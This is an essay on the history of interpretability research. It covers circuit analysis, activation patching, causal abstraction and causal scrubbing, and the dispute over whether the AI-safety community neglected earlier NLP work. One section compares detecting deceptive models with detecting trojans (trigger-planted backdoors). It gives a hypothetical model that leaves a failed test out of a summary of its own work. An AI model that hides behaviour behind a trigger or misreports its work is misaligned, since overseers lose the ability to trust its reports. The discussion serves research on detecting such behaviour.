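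His account of a study by Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, shows what he meant by taste and evidence. The study examined how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, correctly predicts "Mary" after text such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Redwood attributed this to 26 attention heads of seven types, which carry out roughly three steps.

1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
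2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. The later heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise the probability that it comes next.

Some heads made the right answer less likely, and others performed the third step only when the researchers disabled the heads that normally did it.

Nanda thought this was excellent work and a rare example of a well-understood circuit, although critics could fairly object that Redwood had picked an unusually easy task. Redwood had relied mainly on causal interventions. Nanda considered these "a bit less rigorous" than the gold standard of reading the algorithm directly from the weights, but much easier to apply to real models. An NLP researcher could have agreed with all of this and still asked why 26 heads and one type of sentence deserved so much effort. That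 difference in taste is real, but nobody can reliably classify a paper by it.

### Activation patching and ROME

Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the problem with the fact-editing paper by Meng and colleagues. Meng and colleagues first located where a model retrieves a fact, then changed the fact with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in a model. For example, the model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". It then runs again with random noise added to the representation of "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer gives the right answer. During this second run, one internal activation at a time is restored to its value from the first run. If restoring an activation brings "Paris" back, that activation probably carries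 information about the tower's location.

ROME changes a fact by editing the weights of one layer. If the layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, ROME replaces *W* with *W* + *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers. This changes the output by *u*(*v*·*x*), where *v*·*x* is a single number that measures how closely *x* matches *v*. If *v* matches the activations for the Eiffel Tower and little else, the edit can make the model place the tower in Rome while leaving most other facts alone.

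Nanda credited the paper with introducing activation patching, though NLP researchers dispute this. He listed both activation patching and causal tracing as mechanistic interpretability techniques but put ROME under "Non-MI Techniques". The table shows where he placed these and several other methods.

| Technique | What the researcher does | Nanda's heading |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation with its value from another input | Mechanistic |
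| Causal tracing | Adds noise to part of the input, then restores single activations | Mechanistic |
| Maximum activating examples | Collects the inputs on which a neuron is most active | Mechanistic |
| ROME | Edits one layer's weights to change a fact | Non-mechanistic |
| Probing | Trains a classifier to find a concept in activations | Non-mechanistic |
| Integrated gradients | Estimates how much a neuron's activation matters | Non-mechanistic |
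| Saliency maps | Marks the pixels that most influenced the output | Non-mechanistic |

Saphra and Wiegreffe make the case of ROME sound a little more damning than it is. Nanda was sorting techniques, and his entry for ROME describes only the editing method. Editing a model is different from explaining it, so it is reasonable to list the tracing and the editing under different headings. But that splits the paper between the two headings, so his list doesn't settle whether the paper as a whole was mechanistic interpretability.

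The rest of Nanda's table is harder to defend, because no single technical test produces its two lists. If the test is whether a technique examines the model's internals, probing and integrated gradients, which he excludes, would qualify. If the test is whether the researcher intervenes on the model, maximum activating examples, which he includes, would fail, because collecting them only involves reading activations, as a probe does. He also called such examples weak evidence about what a neuron detects. Requiring that a technique explain the model without changing it would rule out ROME but not probing.

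Nanda's familiarity with the techniques explains the lists better. He introduced the second list as techniques that were less central and outside his main expertise, and warned that it probably contained errors. The division was a sensible guide to what his colleagues used in 2022, but it soon became outdated. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Nanda's own 2023 work as an example of gradient-based attribution returning to mechanistic interpretability.

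### "Traditional interpretability" and what newcomers read

Some members of the community had a name for everyone else. A safety researcher who criticised the community's insularity in 2023 wrote that he had heard people divide the subject into mechanistic interpretability and, somewhat pejoratively, "traditional interpretability". His is a second-hand report, and it doesn't show how common the phrase was. (Saphra and Wiegreffe also write of a "traditional" NLP community, but with no disdain.)

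Used this way, the phrase covered explainability researchers who produced saliency maps for users, vision researchers who studied what networks represent, and NLP researchers who probed and intervened on language models. These groups had little in common except being outside the safety-based community. Grouping them together made it easy to assume that the well-known failures of saliency maps counted against NLP research too.

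"Traditional" interpretability was also most of the field. *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey by Räuker and colleagues of methods for studying model internals, had 21 subsections on different kinds of research. One was about circuits, and the safety-based community accounted for a significant part of the work in only four. Nanda recommended the survey in his explainer. In his reading list from the same year, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, he told people trying to enter the field which parts of each paper to study and which to skip. A reader asked in the comments why he had treated the survey as part of "the rest of interpretability" when it too was about internal structure. Nanda conceded the point and admitted that he had only skimmed the survey, but said he meant to read it properly.

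Saphra and Wiegreffe write that popular guides often began their accounts of language model research in 2021 or 2022, which would leave out nearly everything NLP researchers had published about LSTMs and BERT. They give one example from 2023 and two from 2024, so their evidence is better for the end of this period than for its beginning. Nanda's explainer was more inclusive. It had a short entry on "BERTology", the study of BERT, with a link to a survey, and it recommended two well-known papers on what interpretability should mean.

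The same critic also wrote that he had often heard members of the community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of concentrating on the literature. Nanda's published advice was milder. He told beginners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models, and he offered reading around the field as one of three ways to continue after the basics. But by "the field" he meant papers on mechanistic interpretability, and he noted that there were not many. MATS listed reviewing literature among the skills it wanted its scholars to acquire.

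Beginners have good reason to learn by doing, because they can test an idea about a small language model within minutes, which is impossible in most sciences, and trying to reproduce a result usually teaches them more than only reading about it. Shared tools and a list of open problems also let people without a supervisor contribute. A common goal helped them agree on which problems were worth the effort, and they could build on each other's work without waiting for a conference.

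Nanda's research on "grokking" shows what this approach could achieve without knowledge of the literature on BERT. Grokking occurs when a network memorises its training examples and, much later, suddenly begins to solve new ones. Nanda studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. He found that it used trigonometric identities, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which turn the addition of two numbers into multiplications of waves. He also found that the network built this general solution gradually while it still relied on memorisation, and that its performance on new examples jumped only when it discarded the memorised answers.

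A student who wanted to probe a language model did need to know the earlier research on probing. In his entry on the subject, Nanda explained how to train a linear classifier on examples with and without a feature, and wrote that the resulting direction "likely corresponds to that feature". He linked to a literature review but did not mention control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang had proposed three years earlier because a probe can score well by memorising its training labels.

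## Complaints about missing citations, and the replies, 2023–2024

The most detailed criticism of how the safety-based community treated earlier work came from inside that community. In 2023, "Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research" was published by Stephen Casper, the critic who had heard colleagues speak of "traditional interpretability". Casper posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as scasper, and he thanked Olah and Nanda, among others, for discussions.

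The post was the fifth of twelve in a series on making interpretability useful to engineers, for example for simple debugging. When AXRP interviewed Casper in May 2023, he said the field needed a mix of engineering and basic science, and that if powerful AI systems might arrive very soon, many people should be working on tools to evaluate them. He cared most that the community stop repeating work others had done, more than that older researchers get credit. He also wanted it to keep its ties with the wider field, draw on past ideas and pursue a range of approaches.

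Casper, a co-author of the survey by Räuker and colleagues, argued that the community's interests were narrow because its work made up a significant part of only four of the survey's 21 subsections. This figure counts topics, as Casper and his co-authors divided them, rather than citations. A group can concentrate on four topics and still know the other 17 well, so the count cannot show what anyone had read.

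His stronger claim was that the community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed several paradigms". He made five comparisons. Two of them involve *causal scrubbing*, a 2022 method for testing a hypothesis about what a network computes, and *polysemanticity*, the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several unrelated things.

| Research in the safety-based community | What Casper compared it with | His complaint |
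|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | Program synthesis, program induction and translation between programming languages | He knew of nobody in the community who had pointed out the connection |
| Looking for hypotheses by finding parts of a network that a task doesn't need | Network compression | The approach may be neither new nor useful |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | Entanglement | Two groups were studying the same problems under different names |
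| Detecting deception | Detecting trojans | The technical problems are almost identical |
| Contrast-consistent search | Self-supervised contrastive probing | The name is new, and the paper did not discuss earlier probes |

The last complaint is the smallest, and Casper described part of it as nitpicking. He thought "self-supervised" was a better term than "unsupervised" because the method needs contrasting pairs of statements. He also wrote that Burns and colleagues called their classifier a probe without engaging with the literature on probing, although other researchers had already trained probes without labels. These choices don't make the results wrong, but they make the earlier probes harder to find for a reader who knows the method only as "contrast-consistent search".

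### Complaints on social media

Academics made similar complaints on social media, and Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint six of them. Only Yonatan Belinkov, the BlackboxNLP founder, named the people he was criticising. In 2023 he welcomed "important work" by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on interpreting and controlling language models through their representations, but regretted that it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years. His description fits "Representation Engineering", a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he thought the omitted research included direct precedents and better baselines.

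*On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a forum comment on a popular essay about the Representation Engineering paper, points out that training a linear classifier, or probe, on activations is an "extremely well known technique". As far as the commenter could tell, the paper's own comparison showed that a probe reads concepts from a model just as well as the new method. The commenter had trouble working out what the paper had compared, thought one experiment was weak evidence, and allowed that a probe might need more examples. But if a probe does equally well, citing earlier work on probes does more than give credit, because readers need that literature to judge how much the new method adds.

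Whether this paper counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on the definition. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* groups representation engineering, contrast-consistent search and ordinary probes under "concept-based interpretability", which starts from a high-level concept such as honesty and looks for it in the model. The review describes mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, as working from the bottom up. By this scheme, two of the papers that critics identified most precisely are not mechanistic, but they belong in the dispute because of who wrote them.

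The other five complaints are harder to connect to particular papers. In 2023 Shauli Ravfogel wrote about a post involving an autoencoder, a network trained to compress or rewrite its input and then recover it. He said many of the post's claims had appeared before, that it did not acknowledge much of the previous work, and that this was "not atypical". Anthropic's 2023 report on sparse autoencoders fits his description, but other posts from that year might too.

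Saphra and Wiegreffe quote only the words "not new" from Yoav Artzi's complaint, which was milder than that suggests and did not mention citations. Something he had seen about distributional semantics, the study of word meaning through the contexts in which words appear, reminded him of an example in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. He wrote that the ability was "likely not new" but that current language models probably had it to a much higher degree.

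Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". He named no one, and his "we" might include his own colleagues. In 2024 Tim Davidson found it both exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic interpretability community rediscover that activations can lie on curved shapes with unusual topologies, such as rings. He did not name a paper, but he recommended another researcher's work to anyone who wanted to "skip some steps".

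In a 2023 post, Michael Saxon complained that many people who studied language models did not engage meaningfully with ACL literature. He also blamed NLP's own policies, which he thought made it harder for early-career researchers to release and publicise preprints than it was for those who published mainly at machine learning conferences.

Some of the neglected work was outside NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite a pseudonymous 2023 post that urged Anthropic to build on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than seem necessary. Its author thought academics in such fields could contribute far more than people who posted on LessWrong.

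These posts show what annoyed several well-informed researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe chose them to illustrate a clash between the communities, not as a sample of opinion, so the posts cannot show how many NLP researchers felt the same way.

### Four separate charges

The critics often conflated four charges: that researchers did not know earlier work, that they did not cite it, that they gave it new names, and that they claimed too much novelty. Each charge needs different evidence, and any one can be true of a paper when the others are not.

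A missing citation does not prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work. In the comments on Casper's post, a reader pointed to research on causal abstraction by Geiger, Icard and Potts that seemed closely related to causal scrubbing. Someone who had worked on causal scrubbing replied that they had known this research well before writing their post and considered their own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. They hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper. Casper also thought that Olah and his co-authors had known about the literature on entanglement in 2017 and 2020. Researchers' statements about their own reading are better evidence of ignorance. Nanda, for example, admitted that he had only skimmed the survey by Räuker and colleagues.

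An omitted citation is easy to establish, since anyone can read the list of references. The critic then has to show that the missing work was close enough for readers to need it. The result can also depend on which version one checks, because researchers often published a forum post first and a paper with a fuller account of related work later. Belinkov's and Ravfogel's complaints are mainly about omitted citations.

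A critic who alleges renaming must show that the two names refer to the same thing and that the older one was already standard. Casper believed that both conditions held for entanglement in 2020, though he traced the use of "superposition" for word representations to a 2016 paper from outside the safety-based community. Whether renaming does harm is a separate question, since people can usually learn a second name for an idea. Casper, writing as scasper, gave his own experience as evidence of harm, saying that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him. He is only one person, but he had just helped write a survey of the whole subject, and a newcomer would presumably have had more trouble.

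Showing that researchers overstated their novelty requires a passage in which they claim to have done something first and an earlier publication in which someone else did it. Casper came closest to showing this with a 2022 Anthropic paper on an activation function that makes neurons in the same layer compete. He wrote that the paper's thin discussion of earlier work "gives the impression" of more novelty than there was, since the image classifier AlexNet had used a form of competition between neurons in 2012. But he quoted no passage in which the researchers explicitly claimed to be first. One commenter told him that his case would be much stronger if he could point to someone claiming a result was new when it was already in a particular earlier paper.

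"Reinvention" can mean any of these, or several at once. Andreas and Davidson wrote of reinventing and rediscovering, which implies that people had not known the earlier work, but they gave no evidence about what anyone knew.

### The case for the defence

Many readers agreed with Casper, and one reported seeing the same problem in alignment research on learning human values. Others disputed his standard of evidence. In the most substantial reply, a commenter called it completely normal for several groups to work on a topic, each with its own terms and ways of thinking. The commenter saw a real problem when a group uses its own terms only because it is cut off from everyone else, and this causes confusion or wastes effort, but thought that much of Casper's evidence was equally consistent with the normal situation.

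The same commenter argued that two groups often publish on the same idea but rarely do the same technical work. Exact repetition is less common than people think, and is valuable in science anyway. With hindsight, one can find a forerunner for almost any paper, and academics joke that somebody always complains about not being cited. The test is whether the older paper contains the same experiments and supports the same conclusions, since a general idea can be decades older than the first useful result based on it.

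In another exchange in the comments, a reader cited finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for reasoning about causes, as a reinvention of academic research on how to learn causal variables from data. When someone asked for a page in the academic literature where the framework's content already appeared, the reader explained that they had meant only that the same question motivated both approaches, and agreed that the frameworks were distinct. The shared question is a good reason for Garrabrant's readers to look at the academic work, but it doesn't make his framework a reinvention.

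One commenter, who had voted the post down, went further and argued that reframing is valuable in itself, because people do not see everything that follows from their knowledge and evidence. Putting an old idea in new terms can reveal implications that nobody had noticed. Someone who works out a method independently also learns how to find such methods, which they would not learn by taking it from a paper. The commenter who had distinguished the two situations also saw some value in renaming, because two names can preserve two ways of thinking about an idea even if the versions are formally equivalent.

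Casper, again posting as scasper, accepted that reframing can be productive but denied that this justified "redundant work in isolation". He asked for a defence of the specific cases he had raised, and nobody in that discussion defended the case of polysemanticity and entanglement. Some of the benefits his critics described also depend on contact between the groups. People can only use one way of thinking about an idea to inform another if they know both, and a new framing is easiest to appreciate when its author explains how it differs from the old one.

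He also said that the main problem was the confusion and duplicated effort caused by the line of research the early papers had started, not the missing citations. That charge is more serious and much harder to prove, because it requires finding projects that people would have run differently had they known the older work. His post gives examples of overlapping ideas but does not trace any particular wasted project.

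### Circuit analysis and program synthesis

Casper's broadest comparison concerned circuit analysis. He divided the work into two steps, proposing a hypothesis about what a network is doing and then testing it. He expected methods such as causal scrubbing to make testing manageable, but he saw proposing the hypothesis as the hard part, because a precise hypothesis about a mechanism amounts to a program.

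Computer science already had fields, such as program synthesis and program induction, in which a system searches for a program that meets a specification or reproduces given examples. Casper argued that researchers do something similar when they work from a network's inputs and outputs, and that working from its internal structure resembles translating between programming languages.

Casper drew a discouraging conclusion from these fields because their methods struggled with large problems. Even translation between Python and Java relied on many hand-written rules, although both languages, unlike a network's weights, were designed to be readable. Casper cited a 2020 paper for the limited success of language models at translating code, but they have become much better at it since.

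Casper thought the community's successes had concealed the difficulty of the problem, since they explained small processes that a person could easily program by hand. He argued that such results were no more likely to help with large models than writing simple algorithms by hand was to help automate program synthesis. He recommended existing automated methods, including ones that extract decision trees from networks or distil networks into short programs. Some of these seemed to him to be ahead of the safety-based community on its own goals, though he acknowledged that such work had not yet scaled up or solved many practical problems.

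One commenter thought the connection to program synthesis was possible but "far from obvious", and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word. Another pointed out that Olah and Nanda had both written about reverse engineering compiled software, a closer parallel that Casper had not discussed, and that Nanda had consulted an expert on it. Casper replied that these posts offered analogies but no methods. A third commenter suggested that almost any explanation could count as a program. Equations for the movement of the stars, for instance, are rules for calculating what will happen next. By that standard, astronomers also do program synthesis, so it is hardly a criticism to say that circuit researchers do.

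Nanda's study of modular addition shows a limit of comparing circuit analysis to program synthesis. Program synthesis usually succeeds with any program that performs the task, whereas circuit analysis has to find the one the network uses. Given examples of the network's inputs and outputs, a synthesis system could return a one-line program that adds *x* and *y* and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The program would be correct for every input, but Nanda already knew the task. He wanted to learn how this network performs it, and the one-line program contains none of the trigonometric identities he found in the weights.

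The comparison with translation avoids this objection, because a translator starts from the original program, not just its behaviour. Casper found a neighbouring field with relevant experience and a good reason to doubt that people could explain large models by hand, but he did not identify a translation technique that circuit researchers had unknowingly reinvented.

The doubt about scale led to a separate argument over toy problems. The commenter who objected to "reinventing" wrote that in a huge number of cases, solving toy problems had led scientists to theories that helped with real ones. Quantum mechanics fits this pattern, since physicists developed much of it by studying hydrogen, which has one electron, before they could calculate much about larger atoms. The nearest parallel in interpretability is induction heads, which researchers worked out in tiny models before finding correlational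 evidence that they mattered in large ones.

Casper accepted the general point but thought these toy problems were different because they skipped the step that makes the real problem hard. A person supplied the program, and nobody had shown how to find one automatically for a large network. He added that toy work should eventually produce tools that compete with other engineering methods, and that he saw no clear trend toward this after about six years of circuit research. The commenter who had mentioned reverse engineering replied that it was too early to judge such a small group. Neither answer helps settle whether the community had neglected earlier research, because a method can be original and still fail to scale.

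### Deception and trojans

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears. An image classifier with a trojan might label animals correctly unless the photograph has a small yellow square in one corner, in which case it always labels the animal "bird". Casper wrote that detecting and fixing deception was "an almost identical technical problem" to detecting and fixing trojans.

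The one difference Casper saw between trojans and deception was the source of the behaviour. Someone plants a trojan through the training data, so the model learns the behaviour it was trained to learn. Deception would typically arise because training left the model with a goal that its developers had not intended. He thought this difference often matters little to an engineer who has to find the behaviour.

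A commenter objected that the behaviours differ as well. Whether something counts as deception depends partly on the reasoning behind it, and the resulting behaviour may look much like honesty. Methods for finding trojans would be enough if deception just meant acting very differently whenever certain cues appeared. But if a model summarises its own work and leaves out a failed test, the summary might read exactly like one from a model that had made an honest mistake, and there need not be any trigger for a detector to find.

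The comparison covers one important case, a model that behaves well until it recognises an opportunity to do something else. Trojan research is useful there, partly because researchers who plant a trojan know what a detector should find. But it covers much less of the everyday deception in the failed test example, so "almost identical" was too strong.

The comparison is also weak evidence of insularity. Casper wrote that the connection was not "a major blind spot", because many researchers in the community understood it and were doing excellent work on trojans. He only wanted everyone else to understand it too. None of the four charges applies to people who already knew the research and were contributing to it.

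### Citation data

Neither Casper nor Saphra and Wiegreffe measured how often the two groups cite each other. Casper counted the subsections of a survey. Saphra counted the ICML 2020 papers that cited vision or ACL conferences, but that count covers machine learning as a whole and predates most of the disputed research. The critics' case in 2023 and 2024 therefore rests on examples and testimony. The people who testified knew the literature well, and some had written parts of it, but this familiarity is also why they noticed the omissions.

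To measure the pattern, researchers would have to assign papers to each group, which is difficult because authors' backgrounds are hard to classify. They would then have to decide which earlier papers each one should have cited, preferably without knowing who wrote it. They would also need a baseline, because NLP researchers overlook relevant work as well. If safety-based papers omitted half of the closest precedents and comparable ACL papers omitted nearly as many, the complaint would be about academic habits in general. The researchers would also have to count the safety-based work that NLP papers omit, since Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many NLP researchers did not know the safety-based community existed. Forum posts would need separate treatment because they do not go through peer review, where a referee can ask for a missing reference.

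## Were the causal methods reinvented?

Causal methods intervene on a model's activations, usually by replacing one with its value from another run. They fit the narrow technical definition of mechanistic interpretability better than most methods do. If the safety-based community reinvented them, the same experiment should appear twice, the second time without credit to the first. A reader can therefore settle much of the argument about credit by reading the main papers in order of date and checking what each one did and whom it cited.

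Half a dozen works published between 2020 and 2022 make up most of the history. Only the last two, both by Redwood Research, came from the safety-based community.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Vig and colleagues took causal mediation analysis from statistics, where it separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. In a standard example, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the patient's health and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the *mediator*. In a language model, the change to the input text corresponds to the drug, the prediction to the patient's health, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

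The *total effect* is how much the prediction changes when "man" replaces "nurse" in the text. The *indirect effect* is the change when the text still says "nurse" but the mediator takes its value for "man". The *direct effect* is the change when the text says "man" but the mediator keeps its value for "nurse". Vig and colleagues measured the prediction as odds, the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", and each effect as the proportional change in those odds. In the nurse example, the odds rise from 0.14 to 13.1, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

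Their main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-2 models. To study neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could finish with "was caring" or "was screaming". In GPT-2 Small, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect as intervening on all of them. This result locates the bias mostly in the middle layers but doesn't explain what information the heads pass to one another.

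Others had intervened on language models before Vig and colleagues, who did not claim to be the first. Their paper cited a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues that altered the hidden states of a recurrent network, and a 2020 method by Elazar and colleagues for removing linguistic information from a transformer's activations.

Also in 2020, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts published a BlackboxNLP paper that used the *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs a model on two inputs and replaces the activations at one location in the first run with those from the second. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the 2020 paper used an early form of this analysis to explain how transformers handle new combinations of negation and related word meanings. An interchange intervention changes the network in the same way as giving the "nurse"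 neuron its value for "man", but the researcher compares the result with something different.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks the network follows an algorithm that adds *x* and *y*, stores the sum at a particular location, and then adds *z*. For the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. To test the hypothesis, the researcher replaces the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should compute 4 + 5 + 3 and output 12. When such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

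An indirect effect measures how much an activation affects the output. An interchange intervention can test a prediction of the exact output, which is a stricter test of what the activation represents.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a BERT model trained to judge how two sentences relate. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, against 46.3% for an LSTM. To see whether BERT compared the sentences phrase by phrase, as a logical algorithm for the task does, they took 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly and ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs. The predictions did not always hold, but for nearly every step of the algorithm they found a sizeable set of examples on which every swap gave the predicted answer. The sets for the LSTM were much smaller.

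They also trained probes on the same activations. For one step, computing the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, the probes found the information at nearly every location tested, and measuring selectivity did not change this result. The swaps identified only a few locations where the model used that information as predicted.

### One experiment in two vocabularies

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied mediation analysis to factual recall. For causal tracing, the method in the Eiffel Tower example, they defined the total effect as the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the noisy run. The indirect effect was how much of that lost probability they recovered by restoring one activation.

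Meng and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL and 1,000 factual statements. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Around that position, the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, contributed much more than attention (at most 6.6 points, against 1.6). They therefore chose a feed-forward layer to edit.

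Someone who learned the technique as "activation patching" would usually describe such an experiment without mentioning mediation. An invented example shows how closely the two descriptions match. A model reads a clean prompt, where the right answer is "Mary", and a corrupted prompt, where it prefers "John". Before computing probabilities, the model gives every token a score called a *logit*. Researchers often report the *logit difference*, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and rises to 2 when one attention head in the corrupted run is given its activation from the clean run.

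| Calculation | In activation patching | In causal mediation analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − (−1) = 4 | Gap between the clean and corrupted runs | Total effect |
| 2 − (−1) = 3 | Change produced by the patch | Indirect effect |
| 3 / 4 = 75% | Share of the gap recovered | Share of the total effect that passes through the head |

Meng and colleagues also subtract one run's result from another's, but they use probabilities instead of logits. The match with Vig and colleagues is only in form, because they measure effects as proportional changes in odds. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two tokens, so the odds in this example are about 20.09 on the clean prompt, 0.368 on the corrupted one and 7.39 after patching. The total effect is 20.09/0.368 − 1, or 53.6, and the indirect effect is 7.39/0.368 − 1, or 19.1. On this scale, the head accounts for 36% of the total effect.

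So the same operation on the same network gives 75% or 36%, depending on the scale, and readers cannot compare percentages from two papers without knowing which scale each used. The findings about gender bias did not depend on this choice, because Vig and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analyses with other measures, including plain differences.

### From important heads to a complete circuit

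In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary" in the sentence about John and the store, from input to prediction. This was a more ambitious aim than finding the heads that matter. Nanda praised this Redwood study as a rare example of a well-understood circuit.

Ordinary patching does not separate a head's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed *path patching*, which sends the changed activation only to chosen parts of the network and leaves the other attention heads unchanged. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name should come next.

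Path patching, applied backwards from the output, first identified the heads that copy "Mary" into the prediction, then four earlier heads that steer the copying heads away from "John", and then the heads that detect the repeated name.

Over 100,000 sentences, the full model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of every attention head outside it with averages. This changed the average logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

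That test can be misleading. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, came even closer to the full model, differing by only 0.1. But when Wang and colleagues removed all the main copying heads from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads, which the smaller circuit lacks, took over.

They therefore added a test of completeness, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking that performance fell equally in both. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one type at a time. But it failed when they searched for the most damaging combinations, with the gap between circuit and model reaching 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

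Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Because the model relies on detecting which name occurs twice, a passage that repeats both names should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about Mary's day between the two mentions of John, so that "Mary" occurred twice as well. The model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of such passages, up from 0.7%. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

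Researchers still build on this example. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the same model and task, partly because new findings could be compared with the existing literature on the circuit.

### Testing a whole hypothesis at once

Work on the name-copying circuit had exposed the problem of how to tell whether an explanation is good enough, and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) addressed it. Eight researchers wrote the paper, including Buck Shlegeris, who had also worked on the circuit.

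The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of computations and states which part of the network carries out each one. The algorithm then replaces activations in every way the hypothesis permits. If a part of the network supposedly represents some feature of the input, its activation may come from any other input with the same feature, and if the part supposedly doesn't matter, its activation may come from any input at all. If the hypothesis is correct, making all these replacements together should leave the model's performance unchanged.

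In the network that adds three numbers, the stored sum of the first two numbers in (1, 2, 3) could come from a run on (3, 0, 8), because that sum is 3 in both. The output should stay at 6. Geiger and colleagues would also swap in the sum from (4, 5, 6), which is 9, and expect an output of 12.

The Redwood team tested a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the unaltered model's performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. Two hypotheses that each combined two claims about the network scored 88% and 84%, and one that combined all three claims scored 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they are harder to satisfy.

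The second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer model. The simple account of how they work recovered only 35%. Several amendments, including one that let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised the score to 86%. People had been describing induction heads for a year by then, so it was an advance to learn how much the usual description left out.

It is harder to say how good 86% is. One of the researchers wrote in the comments that he had been wrong to think he knew what these percentages meant. In a later review, he still called the measure the most reasonable one available, but said the project had mainly contributed negative results, which had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

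Readers noticed the resemblance to the Stanford work on causal abstraction. One reply called causal scrubbing a "pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. Another commenter thought the two were much closer. In both, a hypothesis is a simple causal graph mapped onto the network, and researchers test it by swapping activations and checking the results against its predictions. The commenter also listed several differences, and the table uses them to compare causal scrubbing with the 2021 version of causal abstraction.

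| | Causal abstraction | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted swaps | Any, including ones that should change the answer | Only those that should preserve the behaviour |
| Swaps per run | One | All permitted swaps together |
| Score | Largest set of examples on which every swap succeeds | Share of the model's performance that survives |

This commenter saw them as differences in how to implement "fundamentally the same idea". The commenter later corrected the list, because Geiger's newer papers allowed several swaps at once, but stood by the main point.

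Another reader asked whether causal scrubbing could also include swaps that should change the model's behaviour, and check that it did change. The reply was that this might be a good idea, but such swaps could put the network into states it never normally reaches, so even a correct hypothesis might fail. That worry is reasonable, but nobody in the exchange mentioned that Geiger and colleagues had published results from a million swaps a year earlier and reported separately on those that should change the model's answer.

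### Attribution patching and the return of gradients

Activation patching is slow because every patch needs its own run of the model. Testing each attention head in GPT-2 Small takes 144 runs for a single pair of prompts, and testing each neuron takes tens of thousands. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) introduced a way to estimate the results with gradients. He had begun the project at Anthropic and gave much of the credit to his colleagues there, including Olah.

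The estimate for one component is

(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient,

where the gradient, taken on the corrupted run, measures how quickly the logit difference changes as the activation changes. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose the head in the invented example has an activation of just two numbers. The clean values are higher than the corrupted ones by 2 and 1.5, and the gradient is 0.5 for the first number and 1 for the second. The estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5, while the real patch moved the logit difference by 3. The formula is a first-order approximation, which means that it follows a straight line from the corrupted run and ignores any curve in the true relationship.

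A model's training software can compute gradients for all components in a single backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) published *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* at BlackboxNLP, describing a method that scores the connections in a network with only two forward passes and one backward pass. They report that it found circuits better than all existing automated methods.

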